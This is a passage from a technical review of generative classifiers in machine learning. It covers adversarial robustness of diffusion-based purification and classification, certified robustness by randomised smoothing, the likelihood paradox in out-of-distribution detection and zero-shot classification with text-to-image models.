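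*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-evaluated both. PixelDefend's designers had reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.031 (about 8/255), and had dismissed attacks on the whole system because gradients computed through the cleaning step vanish. Athalye and colleagues attacked it using an approximate gradient that treats the cleaning step as leaving the image unchanged, and accuracy fell to 9%. Putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained network did not make that network more robust.

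Defense-GAN failed for a different reason. On MNIST, the attackers found adversarial examples among the images its generator could produce. A perfect version of the defence would return such an image unchanged, so it would have 0% accuracy. The real version searches imperfectly for the closest generated image, and its errors defeated this attack. A second attack succeeded 45% of the time. The remaining 55% accuracy therefore came from search errors, and a more accurate search would have lowered it.

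Seven of the nine defences in the study had what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. These gradients are missing or wrong, vary randomly from run to run, or become too small or too large to follow. They stop an attack from finding adversarial examples, but the examples still exist.

### Diffusion purification under stronger tests

Nie and colleagues revived purification in 2022 with DiffPure, which adds noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it. The noise is meant to drown out the attacker's perturbation. More noise hides the perturbation better but also erases the features that identify the class, so DiffPure can add only a moderate amount. Nie and colleagues reported 71.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L∞ attacks of size 8/255.

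Calculating an exact gradient through all the denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so the original tests used a numerical method that needs less. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that this method gives poor gradients. They got better ones by calculating them directly through a shorter chain of denoising steps.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with a perturbation size of about 8/255. The last three rows come from Lee and Kim, who used 512 test images. ADP is an older purifier built on a model closely related to diffusion models, and GDMP is a diffusion purifier that steers the cleaned image towards the input.

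| Purifier | Earlier test | Stronger test |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| DiffPure | 74.4% | 46.8% |

The earlier tests of ADP and GDMP used the same kind of approximate gradient that had broken PixelDefend, an earlier purifier, in 2018. Against ADP and GDMP, this attack made the defences look stronger than they were.

DiffPure's measured accuracy fell further after this study. With the larger classifier used for the 71.29% figure, Lee and Kim measured 51.13%, and *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.83% under a stronger attack on 512 images.

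### Noise that hides mistakes

DiffPure draws new noise each time it cleans an image, so a gradient from a single run is partly specific to that run's noise. An attacker has to average gradients over many runs, each of which takes a lot of compute. In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure had 63.6% accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and 46.8% against PGD with gradients averaged over 20 runs. AutoAttack is usually the harder test, but its standard form is not well suited to randomised defences.

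Researchers disagree about how to treat this randomness. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a test in which robust accuracy dropped to 16.8% once the evaluators controlled the noise. That figure probably understates the robustness of a defence that keeps its random draws secret. But secrecy offers limited protection because, as with deep Bayes, an attacker can resubmit an image until the defence fails on one draw.

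The other weak point is the classifier behind the purifier. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) observed that when DiffPure was attacked, the cleaned image still showed the right object, but enough of the perturbation survived to fool the discriminative network. When they replaced that network with a diffusion classifier and kept DiffPure's cleaning step, accuracy under attack rose from 53.5% to 69.9%.

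Purifiers have continued to improve. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) adds much more noise than DiffPure, then guides the denoised image towards a point near the original but not too near. If the guidance continues to the end, the diffusion model rebuilds the attacker's perturbation and robust accuracy drops to almost zero. With proper tuning, NADD reached robust accuracy of about 60% on CIFAR-10 under averaged PGD and 71% under AutoAttack.

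Nguyen and colleagues also claim a robust accuracy of 44.23% on ImageNet at 4/255, which they call a record among both adversarial training and purification methods. For ImageNet they report only accuracy under AutoAttack, which on CIFAR-10 was 11 points higher than accuracy under PGD. Adversarially trained networks have also done better, reaching 56.42% in one 2026 study.

### Two forerunners that classify directly

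The joint energy-based model (JEM), which Grathwohl and colleagues published in 2020, gives a second meaning to an ordinary classifier's outputs. A network normally produces a number f_y(x) for each class and converts these numbers into label probabilities. JEM also treats them as unnormalised log-probabilities of the image and label together:

p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is impractical to compute, but it cancels when the model compares classes:

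p(y|x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σ_c exp(f_c(x))

JEM uses the usual formula for a discriminative classifier, but it is also trained to give real images a high p(x). When Chen and colleagues attacked it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its accuracy was 8.2%, so modelling the image alongside the label had helped only slightly.

The score-based classifier by Zimmermann and colleagues scored 0% in this test, as it had in its designers' own attack. It is closely related to a diffusion classifier but calculates the likelihood differently, by following the image along a path to pure noise and adding up the changes in probability density. A diffusion classifier instead averages over random noise, which may be why even a plain one scored 35.9%.

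### The robust diffusion classifier

Chen and colleagues first asked how robust a diffusion classifier could be if its diffusion model were perfect. For a finite set of images, they derived the model with the lowest possible denoising error. The resulting classifier in effect picks the class whose images lie closest to the input, and its accuracy was 100% under every attack. However, the set included the test images, so the classifier could match each altered picture to its own original. The result is therefore little evidence about how a perfect model would handle new photographs.

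A real diffusion model had much larger denoising errors on attacked images than the perfect one. To reduce them, the researchers added a purification step before generative classification. Their robust diffusion classifier (RDC) first adjusts the image in five steps, changing each pixel by at most 8/255, so that the diffusion model can denoise it more accurately without being told a class. It then compares the classes.

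The table gives accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 test images. The last column is for StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels instead of changing their brightness. The adversarially trained networks learned from extra images generated by a diffusion model.

| Model | No attack | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | StAdv, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training against L∞ | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 2.9% |
| Adversarial training against L2 | 95.9% | 53.3% | 84.8% | 5.1% |
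| DiffPure | 91.0% | 44.5% | 72.7% | 12.9% |
| JEM | 92.9% | 8.2% | 26.4% | 0.1% |
| Score-based classifier | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% | 93.6% |
| RDC's cleaning step + ordinary network | 87.9% | 71.7% | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| RDC | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 89.5% |

Under L∞ attack, RDC beats adversarial training by 4.8 percentage points, or about 24 images. Its advantage is more convincing across attacks, because it came first or second on both standard measures without training against any perturbation, while each adversarially trained network did best on the perturbation it had trained against.

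The StAdv results need more caution. The attack did not lower the plain diffusion classifier's accuracy, although it made most other models misclassify nearly every image. The classifier may be insensitive to small shifts, or the attack may not have worked properly on it. Chen and colleagues report an average improvement of more than 30 points over earlier methods, but most of that comes from the StAdv results.

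RDC also led on two harder datasets, though these tests used smaller samples. On 128 images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it scored 53.1% at 8/255, compared with 42.7% for adversarial training. On 256 ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad categories, it scored 58.4% at 4/255, compared with 56.6%, a difference of only four or five images.

### Which part provides the robustness

RDC's cleaning step gave an ordinary network 71.7% accuracy under L∞ attack, but this depended on the step's randomness. To save time, RDC picks one random noise strength at each cleaning step. When Chen and colleagues averaged over all noise strengths instead, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 2.3%, while a diffusion classifier behind the same averaged cleaning step still scored 73.2%. The generative classifier therefore added robustness that the cleaning step could not provide alone.

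Another experiment suggests that this robustness comes from learning to denoise. The researchers trained a diffusion network with the ordinary classification loss instead of the denoising loss. It reached 82.5% accuracy on normal test images but 0% under attack, and the pictures it generated looked like noise. The two networks had the same kind of architecture, so architecture alone cannot explain the diffusion classifier's robustness. The result also shows that their attacks could defeat a network of this design.

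### How well the attacks tested it

The 75.7% figure comes from AutoAttack with an approximate gradient that ignores the cleaning step. Lee and Kim had found both AutoAttack and this kind of approximation too weak for testing diffusion purifiers. RDC's designers reply that its gradients vary little between runs, whereas they measured DiffPure's gradients to be more than 640 times as random.

They also tried exact gradients, but had enough memory to do this only for a version with one cleaning step instead of five. Accuracy was 69.5% with exact gradients and 69.9% with the approximation. This is good evidence that the approximation works for the one-step version, but its errors could grow over five steps. They tried other adaptive attacks, including one based on the idea that had defeated deep Bayes's detector, and none reduced accuracy more than the standard test did.

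The 35.9% for the plain diffusion classifier is better established, because an attacker can calculate that classifier's gradient directly. By that figure, a diffusion classifier is far more robust than earlier generative classifiers of photographs but only about half as robust as an adversarially trained network.

Nobody appears to have published an independent adaptive attack on RDC or the plain diffusion classifier. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) cites successful attacks on purification, but still cites the original paper for the robustness of diffusion classifiers. RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust classifiers, excludes defences that use randomness or an optimisation loop when classifying, because adaptive attacks have often broken such defences. RDC uses both. Its robustness may be real, but deep Bayes and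 DiffPure also looked strong until outsiders tested them.

RDC is also slow, taking 1.4 seconds per CIFAR-10 image compared with 0.01 seconds for an adversarially trained network. It reaches this speed with a modified diffusion network that estimates the noise for all ten classes at once. Running the standard network separately for each class took almost ten seconds per image.

### A guarantee from averaging over noise

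Certified robustness doesn't depend on how strong the tested attacks were. *DiffSmooth* (2023) defines it as a lower bound on accuracy that holds for every perturbation up to a given size. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) derived such a bound for diffusion classifiers in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*.

The denoising error is an average over many noisy copies of the image. If an attacker changes the image slightly, the noisy copies of the two versions overlap almost completely, so the average can change only a little. The researchers turned this into a limit on how fast the classifier's output can change, however irregular the network is. But they calculated the limit by assuming the worst possible change at every point between the original image and the altered one. The resulting guarantee held up to an L2 distance that averaged only 0.156 and could never exceed 0.39.

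They got larger guarantees from randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. If σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, the label cannot change within an L2 distance of

R = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here p_A is a lower bound on the winning class's share of the vote, and p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's share. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, if σ is 0.5 and the shares are 90% and 10%, then R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. A more decisive vote gives a larger guarantee. Because the shares are estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

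Smoothing works only if the classifier can label noisy images accurately. Ordinary classifiers do this poorly unless they are trained on noisy images, while diffusion models are trained on images at every noise level. But the standard diffusion classifier is designed for clean images, so the researchers derived a new version of its score that estimates how probable a noisy image is under each class.

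The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images that each method classified correctly with a guarantee that no change to the image within the stated L2 distance would alter the classification. The earlier method cleans the noisy copies with a diffusion model and passes them to a discriminative classifier.

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion cleaning + discriminative classifier | 76.6% | 64.6% | 50.4% |
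| Noised diffusion classifier | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% |

No stronger attack can overturn these figures, so they are the firmest evidence that diffusion classifiers are robust. They also show generative classification outperforming purification by four to six percentage points.

The guarantee does not extend to RDC's main result, which is for L∞ attacks of 8/255. Such an attack can change all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, which adds up to an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than twice the largest distance in the table. An L2 guarantee at a distance of 0.75 covers every L∞ attack up to about 3.4/255, so the certificate establishes at least 54.5% accuracy against L∞ attacks of that size.

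### Diffusion models as teachers

Diffusion models can also help train a discriminative classifier, which then runs at its usual speed. The most successful method so far generates extra images for adversarial training. Huang and colleagues report that a network trained on CIFAR-10 with one million generated images was 63.4% accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255. With 20 million images and longer training, the same type of network reached 67.3%.

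They then used the diffusion model's internal features as well. While the classifier trains on an attacked image, an extra term in its loss penalises differences between its features and those the diffusion model computes from the unattacked image with some noise added. The diffusion model stays fixed during training and is not used for classification afterwards.

| Dataset and perturbation size | Generated images only: no attack / AutoAttack | Generated images and features: no attack / AutoAttack |
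|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94.4% / 71.3% | 95.1% / 72.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 68.5% / 36.5% | 70.0% / 37.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 74.4% / 54.3% | 76.3% / 56.4% |

Each row shows the network with the study's highest AutoAttack accuracy on that dataset, and these accuracies are among the strongest recent results. RDC's 75.7% on CIFAR-10 is higher, but its designers measured it on 512 images with a less certain attack, and RDC lost about five points of ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet's full 1,000 classes, the study's 56.4% is well above NADD's 44.2%.

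Building a classifier on the diffusion network itself has worked less well. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) kept a diffusion model fixed and trained only a small classifier on its features, without adversarial training. Their best version on CIFAR-10 was 56% accurate under AutoAttack but 39% under PGD, while a simpler version was 5% accurate under AutoAttack and 49% under PGD. These contradictory results suggest that randomness interfered with the attacks. Huang and colleagues report that accuracy falls substantially when the attacker averages over the noise. With the noise fixed, they found the features more robust than those of a standard network, but only to small perturbations.

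Huang and colleagues also used adversarial training to adapt the diffusion network's encoder directly. The encoder reached 55.8% on CIFAR-10 without any generated images, while a separate classifier that used diffusion features only as a training target reached 57.7%.

One of their control experiments separates the effect of generative training from that of exposure to noise. They trained the same encoder architecture to classify noisy images rather than denoise them, and used its features as the target. The resulting classifier scored 62.6% under attack, compared with 64.1% with features from the diffusion model and about 63.4% with no feature target. The differences are small, but they agree with Chen and colleagues' finding that a diffusion network loses its robustness when it is trained on labels alone. Learning to reconstruct images seems to produce features that are harder to attack,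 and a discriminative classifier can use some of them without modelling the image when it chooses a label.

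## Detecting unfamiliar inputs: models that rate the wrong dataset as more likely

Generative models sometimes fail to give unfamiliar inputs lower likelihoods than familiar ones, even when a person would see the difference at a glance. A classifier that rejects inputs with a low p(x), as deep Bayes's marginal detector did, can therefore miss ordinary pictures from a different source than its training data, which ought to be much easier to detect than attacks. Christopher Bishop proposed this kind of screening for neural networks in 1994, and researchers on a workshop panel were still suggesting it in 2017.

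### House numbers rated above photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a small version of the flow model Glow on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then measured the likelihood it assigned to SVHN's house numbers. They also trained a model on Fashion-MNIST's clothing pictures and tested it on handwritten digits. Likelihoods are given in bits, with fewer bits meaning a higher likelihood.

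| Glow trained on | Tested on new images from | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 1.262 |

The model trained on photographs needs about 3,300 fewer bits for a house number than for a new photograph, so a likelihood threshold would reject the photographs first. The whole distribution of house-number likelihoods is higher, so a few odd images do not explain the result. A Glow model trained on celebrity faces (the CelebA dataset) also assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to faces, and one trained on ImageNet assigned higher likelihoods to both house numbers and CIFAR-10 than to ImageNet images.

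A variational autoencoder and the pixel-by-pixel model PixelCNN also rated the wrong dataset as more likely. Averaging five Glow models did not help, and stopping training early would not have helped either, because the gap was there throughout. But a Glow model trained on house numbers correctly gives CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood.

Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as more anomalous than a random familiar one. A perfect detector scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a detector that always reverses the order scores 0. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, Glow's likelihood scores about 0.08.

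### Simple images need fewer bits

The number of bits a model needs for a dataset is the dataset's entropy, which is the number a perfect model would need, plus the extra bits that come from using the wrong model. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) credits this analysis of the reversal to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem.

The figures for Glow give rough estimates of both parts. A model trained on house numbers encodes them in 2.057 bits per dimension, while the CIFAR-10 model uses 2.389, so unfamiliarity adds about 1,000 bits per image. But house numbers are so much simpler than CIFAR-10 images that they take about 4,300 fewer bits per image, even when each dataset has its own model. The likelihood does include a penalty for unfamiliarity, but the difference in simplicity outweighs it.

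*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) tested this account on 12 datasets. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned the highest likelihood to images of a single colour, followed by handwritten characters. The likelihoods of traffic signs and random noise were among the lowest. When the researchers averaged the pixels of noise images over larger and larger blocks, the likelihood rose as the images became simpler.

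They then compressed each image with ordinary software such as PNG. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96. As a detector of house numbers, PNG size alone had an AUROC of 0.077. Glow, a large neural network trained on photographs, was hardly more informative, with an AUROC of 0.083.

Nalisnick and colleagues gave an earlier, related explanation. House numbers have nearly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them, so they fall in the middle of the range the model learned from those photographs. Fading photographs towards grey raised their likelihood, as this account predicts. The paper's mathematical argument is an approximation and covers only a restricted version of Glow.

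In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) attribute these errors to backgrounds. In their PixelCNN++ model of clothing pictures, an image's likelihood correlated at 0.85 with its share of black pixels. They found a similar problem in DNA. The likelihoods from a model trained on ten classes of bacteria depended heavily on the proportion of the bases G and C, which unrelated bacteria can share.

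The way a flow makes its predictions connects these accounts. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) explain in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that each step of a flow gives an image a high likelihood if the step can predict half of its input values from the other half. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a flow trained on clothing can predict a digit's pixels from their neighbours, even though it has never seen a digit. Large patches of one colour are the easiest to predict, and simple images and plain backgrounds contain many of them.

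Fetaya and colleagues suspected that likelihood training was at fault. Kirichenko and colleagues blame the network's design instead. They prove that for any model with bounded density, another exists that gives every training image the same likelihood but gives any chosen finite set of outliers an arbitrarily high likelihood. Both models get the same training score, so something else must determine which one the network learns. When the researchers narrowed the networks inside a flow so that they could not simply copy neighbouring pixels, the model trained on clothing rated clothing as more likely than digits. The same change improved a model trained on faces but did not quite make it rate faces above house numbers.

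This is good evidence that design matters, but the explanation cannot be specific to flows, because autoencoders, PixelCNN and diffusion models show the same reversal.

### A most probable point that is almost never drawn

A model can give an input a high density and still almost never generate anything like it. Density is probability per unit of volume, and in high dimensions a high-density region can have so little volume that it contains almost none of the total probability.

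A standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, has a log-density equal to a constant minus r²/2 at distance r from the centre. Its density is therefore highest at the centre, where every value is zero. But the square of each value in a random draw averages 1, so the squared distance from the centre is about 3,072 and the distance is about 55.4.

Nearly all draws land at a distance of 53 to 58 from the centre. The chance of landing within half the usual distance is less than 1 in 10⁴²⁴. Yet the log-density is about 1,536 natural-log units (2,200 bits) higher at the centre than at an ordinary draw. The region around distance 55 has so much more volume than the region near the centre that it holds almost all of the probability despite its lower density.

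The typical set consists of inputs whose log-density is close to the average for the distribution. It contains nearly all draws from this Gaussian but not its most probable point. An image of a single colour may likewise have a high density under Glow but lie outside the typical set. Nalisnick and colleagues found that such images needed only 0.589 bits per dimension, far less than any photograph is likely to need.

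This suggests rejecting inputs with unusually high likelihoods as well as those with unusually low ones. In tests by Serrà and colleagues, this change raised Glow's AUROC on house numbers from 0.083 to 0.845. But it lowered the score on faces from 0.621 to 0.458 and made almost no difference on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble CIFAR-10's. No test of this kind can detect unfamiliar images that have ordinary likelihoods, such as CIFAR-100's photographs or blends of two CIFAR-10 photographs, which a flow accepted as real.

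The flow's code for an image may contain more information than the likelihood does. An ordinary image's code should look like random noise, but when Kirichenko and colleagues gave a digit to a model trained on clothing, they could see the digit's outline in the code. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk built a detector on the same principle in *The Signal in the Noise* (2026). It tests whether an image's code has the statistical properties of noise and ignores how probable the code is.

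### High density in a thin region

The Gaussian's centre is a possible draw from that Gaussian, but house numbers do not seem to be rare examples of CIFAR-10 photographs. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, think it much more plausible that the two kinds of image do not overlap at all, and offer an explanation that allows for this.

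Suppose a model in three dimensions puts 99.9% of its probability on a flat sheet and 0.1% on a thread far away. The sheet is about one unit long and wide, the thread is one unit long, and both are 0.00001 units thick. The thread has about a thousandth of the sheet's probability but only a hundred-thousandth of its volume, so its density is about 100 times higher. By a likelihood threshold, points on the thread would therefore count as more normal than points on the sheet, although only one draw in a thousand comes from the thread.

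In this account, house numbers can vary in fewer independent ways than photographs, so they occupy a region with fewer dimensions. This also explains why the reversal happens in only one direction. If a model of house numbers gave photographs a high density, it would have to generate photographs, because they occupy such a large region, and it does not.

Kamkari and colleagues estimate the number of independent directions in which an image can vary within the model's high-density region. Their detector accepts an image only if this number and the likelihood are both high.

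Researchers disagree about whether error in the model's estimate causes the reversal. According to Kamkari and colleagues, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) also explained the reversal by regions of tiny total probability, but attributed it to a poor fit. Kamkari and colleagues object that flows give outliers higher likelihoods than they give their own generated images. A model fits its own output perfectly, so the reversal can occur without a poor fit.

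The two positions are closer than they sound. If house numbers lie outside the distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs, both positions imply that a model giving them a high density is wrong about them. They differ on whether this makes it a poor model overall. In the sheet-and-thread example, putting 0.1% of the probability in the wrong place worsens the fit by only about 0.0014 bits per input, so a model could fit its training data almost perfectly and still have this fault, much as in Fetaya and colleagues' example of the nested shells.

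### Density depends on the encoding

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a perfect density estimate would not guarantee detection of unfamiliar inputs, because density depends on how one records the data. Suppose a quantity is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If one records its square instead, small values crowd together. The density at what used to be 0.1 is then nine times the density at what used to be 0.9, even though the quantity itself has not changed.

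Encoding an image involves many choices, including how the camera responds to light and how software shrinks the picture. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a reversible change of encoding can produce almost any ranking of inputs by density. The typicality test is also sensitive to the choice of encoding.

The argument is weaker if house numbers lie outside the distribution of photographs, since no reversible encoding can turn a density of zero into a positive one. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the photographs makes their density positive everywhere. Trained models also spread some probability over all possible images.

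For a generative classifier, this problem affects detection but not the choice of label. Re-encoding an input multiplies its likelihood under every class by the same factor. That factor cancels when the classifier compares classes, but not when it compares p(x) with a fixed threshold.

The same reasoning suggests fixing this by dividing p(x) by the density under a second model, which cancels the factor again. But choosing what the second model describes means guessing what the unfamiliar inputs will look like. Using a plain likelihood threshold also involves such a guess. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that the likelihood is the best possible detector if unfamiliar inputs are spread uniformly. Whether they are uniform, however, depends on how the inputs are encoded.

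### Repairs and what they cost

Ren and colleagues train the second model on corrupted copies of the training data. Random changes to 10% to 20% of the values destroy most of the recognisable content but leave the background statistics. Their score is

log p(x) − log p_background(x)

If both models describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels and the remaining score depends on the object. With PixelCNN++, this correction raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.095 to 0.931. For detecting digits, with clothing as the familiar data, it raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994.

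Serrà and colleagues use general-purpose compression software as the second model. They subtract the compressed size of an image from the number of bits the generative model needs to encode it, and treat a large difference as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. With this score, Glow's AUROC on house numbers rose from 0.083 to 0.950. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) treats both repairs as the same test with different guesses about the unfamiliar data.

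A different approach is to add noise to an image, remove it with a diffusion model, and measure how much the result differs from the original. The capsule networks similarly rejected images that they reconstructed badly, but the diffusion detector in the table compares images with a pretrained vision network instead of pixel by pixel.

Kamkari and colleagues compared the repairs using the same flow for all flow-based methods and the same diffusion model for all diffusion-based methods. The table gives AUROC, with the familiar dataset listed first in each heading.

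| Detector | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / faces | Clothing / digits | SVHN / CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, likelihood | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.073 | 0.987 |
| Flow, complexity correction | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.939 | 0.771 |
| Flow, likelihood ratio | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.666 | 0.302 |
| Flow, likelihood and dimension | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.951 | 0.987 |
| Diffusion, likelihood | 0.064 | 0.360 | 0.240 | 0.996 |
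| Diffusion, reconstruction | 0.876 | 0.630 | 0.970 | 0.984 |
| Diffusion, likelihood and dimension | 0.944 | 0.648 | 0.912 | 0.996 |

The last column shows that plain likelihood works very well when the unfamiliar images are more complex than the familiar ones, but the complexity correction and the likelihood ratio make detection worse. Earlier comparisons often left this out. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) has similar examples for an autoencoder trained on clothing. Its likelihood separated clothing from random noise perfectly, but with the complexity correction the AUROC was 0.490, no better than guessing.

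Kamkari and colleagues' method avoids this problem, but the comparison slightly overstates its performance. The method has two thresholds, and its AUROC uses the best pair for each unfamiliar dataset, a pair nobody would know in advance.

The repairs also depend on details that seem minor. With Glow on clothing and digits, the score that Serrà and colleagues describe as parameter-free was 0.997 with one compressor, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. The likelihood ratio's score on house numbers fell from 0.931 to 0.299 in Kamkari and colleagues' flow version, and it is only 0.064 in a table that *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reproduces from earlier work. According to the textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), likelihood ratios do not fully solve the problem because one first has to identify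 the background statistics.

### Comparison with discriminative detectors

A discriminative classifier has no p(x), so detectors use its features or output probabilities instead. One common detector, the Mahalanobis method, measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of the nearest class. Another, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network several times with random units switched off and measures how uncertain the predictions are. Outlier exposure also trains the model on unfamiliar images, though not the ones in the test.

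The next table gives AUROC for models trained on CIFAR-10. The figures for typicality, masked reconstruction and the energy-based model come from the reproduced table in the 2026 paper on pretrained representations. Those for dropout and the hyperbolic classifier come from *VOLTA* (2026), and the rest come from Serrà and colleagues. A dash means the source gives no figure.

| Detector | Type | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
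|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, likelihood | Generative | 0.083 | 0.582 |
| Glow, complexity correction | Generative | 0.950 | 0.736 |
| Typicality test | Generative | 0.870 | 0.548 |
| Diffusion, masked reconstruction (LMD) | Generative | 0.992 | 0.604 |
| Energy-based model (Improved CD) | Generative | 0.910 | 0.830 |
| PixelCNN++, outlier exposure | Generative | 0.758 | 0.685 |
| Mahalanobis | Discriminative | 0.991 | – |
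| Monte Carlo dropout | Discriminative | – | 0.842 |
| Hyperbolic classifier | Discriminative | – | 0.861 |
| Classifier, outlier exposure | Discriminative | 0.984 | 0.933 |

On house numbers, the best generative detectors now match the discriminative ones, although masked reconstruction takes about 10,000 passes through the network per image. CIFAR-100 is harder because its photographs have the same style and complexity as the familiar CIFAR-10 ones, so detectors can distinguish them only by content. Most of the generative detectors are not much better than guessing on it. A few CIFAR-100 classes also resemble CIFAR-10 classes, so no method should be expected to score perfectly.

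The complexity correction's 0.736 also overstates how well it detects unfamiliar kinds of images, because Serrà and colleagues compared them with the training images themselves. New CIFAR-10 photographs scored 0.618 in the same test, so part of the 0.736 came from detecting that those particular images were not in the training set.

The figures come from different studies with different networks, so small differences mean little. Outlier exposure comes closest to a direct comparison because the same researchers applied it to both kinds of model. The discriminative model did much better on both datasets.

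Newer diffusion detectors have improved on these results. *EigenScore* (2025) reports an AUROC up to 5% higher than the best earlier diffusion method on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where it says likelihood scores often fail. *DUO* (2026) has the highest average across 12 pairs of datasets among the generative detectors it tested. That comparison excludes discriminative detectors, so it doesn't show whether the gap has closed.

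Discriminative detectors are also unreliable. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), several standard detectors trained on CIFAR-100 averaged only 0.74 to 0.79 over six unfamiliar datasets, including handwritten digits and house numbers.

One way to combine the two approaches is to model a discriminative network's features instead of pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on features from a network that had learned to classify ImageNet. The flows for faces and house numbers each detected the other two datasets almost perfectly, and the one for CIFAR-10 scored 0.73 on house numbers. This is a large improvement, but much of it must come from the labels that shaped the features. Using features also brings back the weakness of deep Bayes, since the detector has no access to anything they leave out.

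A more accurate density model of those features may not help either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) deliberately worsens the fit of the Mahalanobis method's Gaussian model to the training data. In the reported example, detection improved steadily as the fit got worse.

The best evidence for generative detection comes from bacterial DNA rather than photographs. Ren and colleagues tested their model of ten bacterial classes on DNA from 60 classes discovered later. The likelihood ratio scored 0.755, compared with 0.626 for plain likelihood and 0.697 for the best discriminative detector. Each sequence had only 250 bases. The researchers had tuned the method on 60 other unfamiliar classes, which gave them a better idea than usual of what to expect.

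A generative classifier's likelihood therefore needs a correction before it can be used to recognise unfamiliar inputs, and a correction that suits one kind of unfamiliar input can fail on another. Even corrected detectors have mostly done worse than classifiers trained on labels when the unfamiliar inputs are photographs that differ from the training data only in their subject matter.

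## Text-to-image models as classifiers: shape bias and human-like errors

A text-to-image model learns to generate an image from a caption by training on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. Two of the best known, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen, are diffusion models, so the denoising test described earlier can turn them into classifiers without further training. Two research groups did this in 2023. The resulting classifiers relied on shape rather than texture about as much as people do, but later tests showed that they also relied heavily on backgrounds.

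### Choosing a caption by its denoising error

To classify a photograph, researchers write a caption for each label, such as "a photo of a heron" and "a photo of a truck", and pick the caption that gives the smallest denoising error. They call this zero-shot classification because the model gets no labelled examples from the task, although its training data may contain similar pictures.

From one noise sample to the next, the difference in error between two captions varies much less than the error itself, so both groups tested every caption on the same noisy copies. They also dropped unlikely labels early. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Clark and Jaini, 2023) found that sharing the noise cut the number of samples needed by a factor of about 100, and dropping labels cut it by a further factor of 8 to 10.

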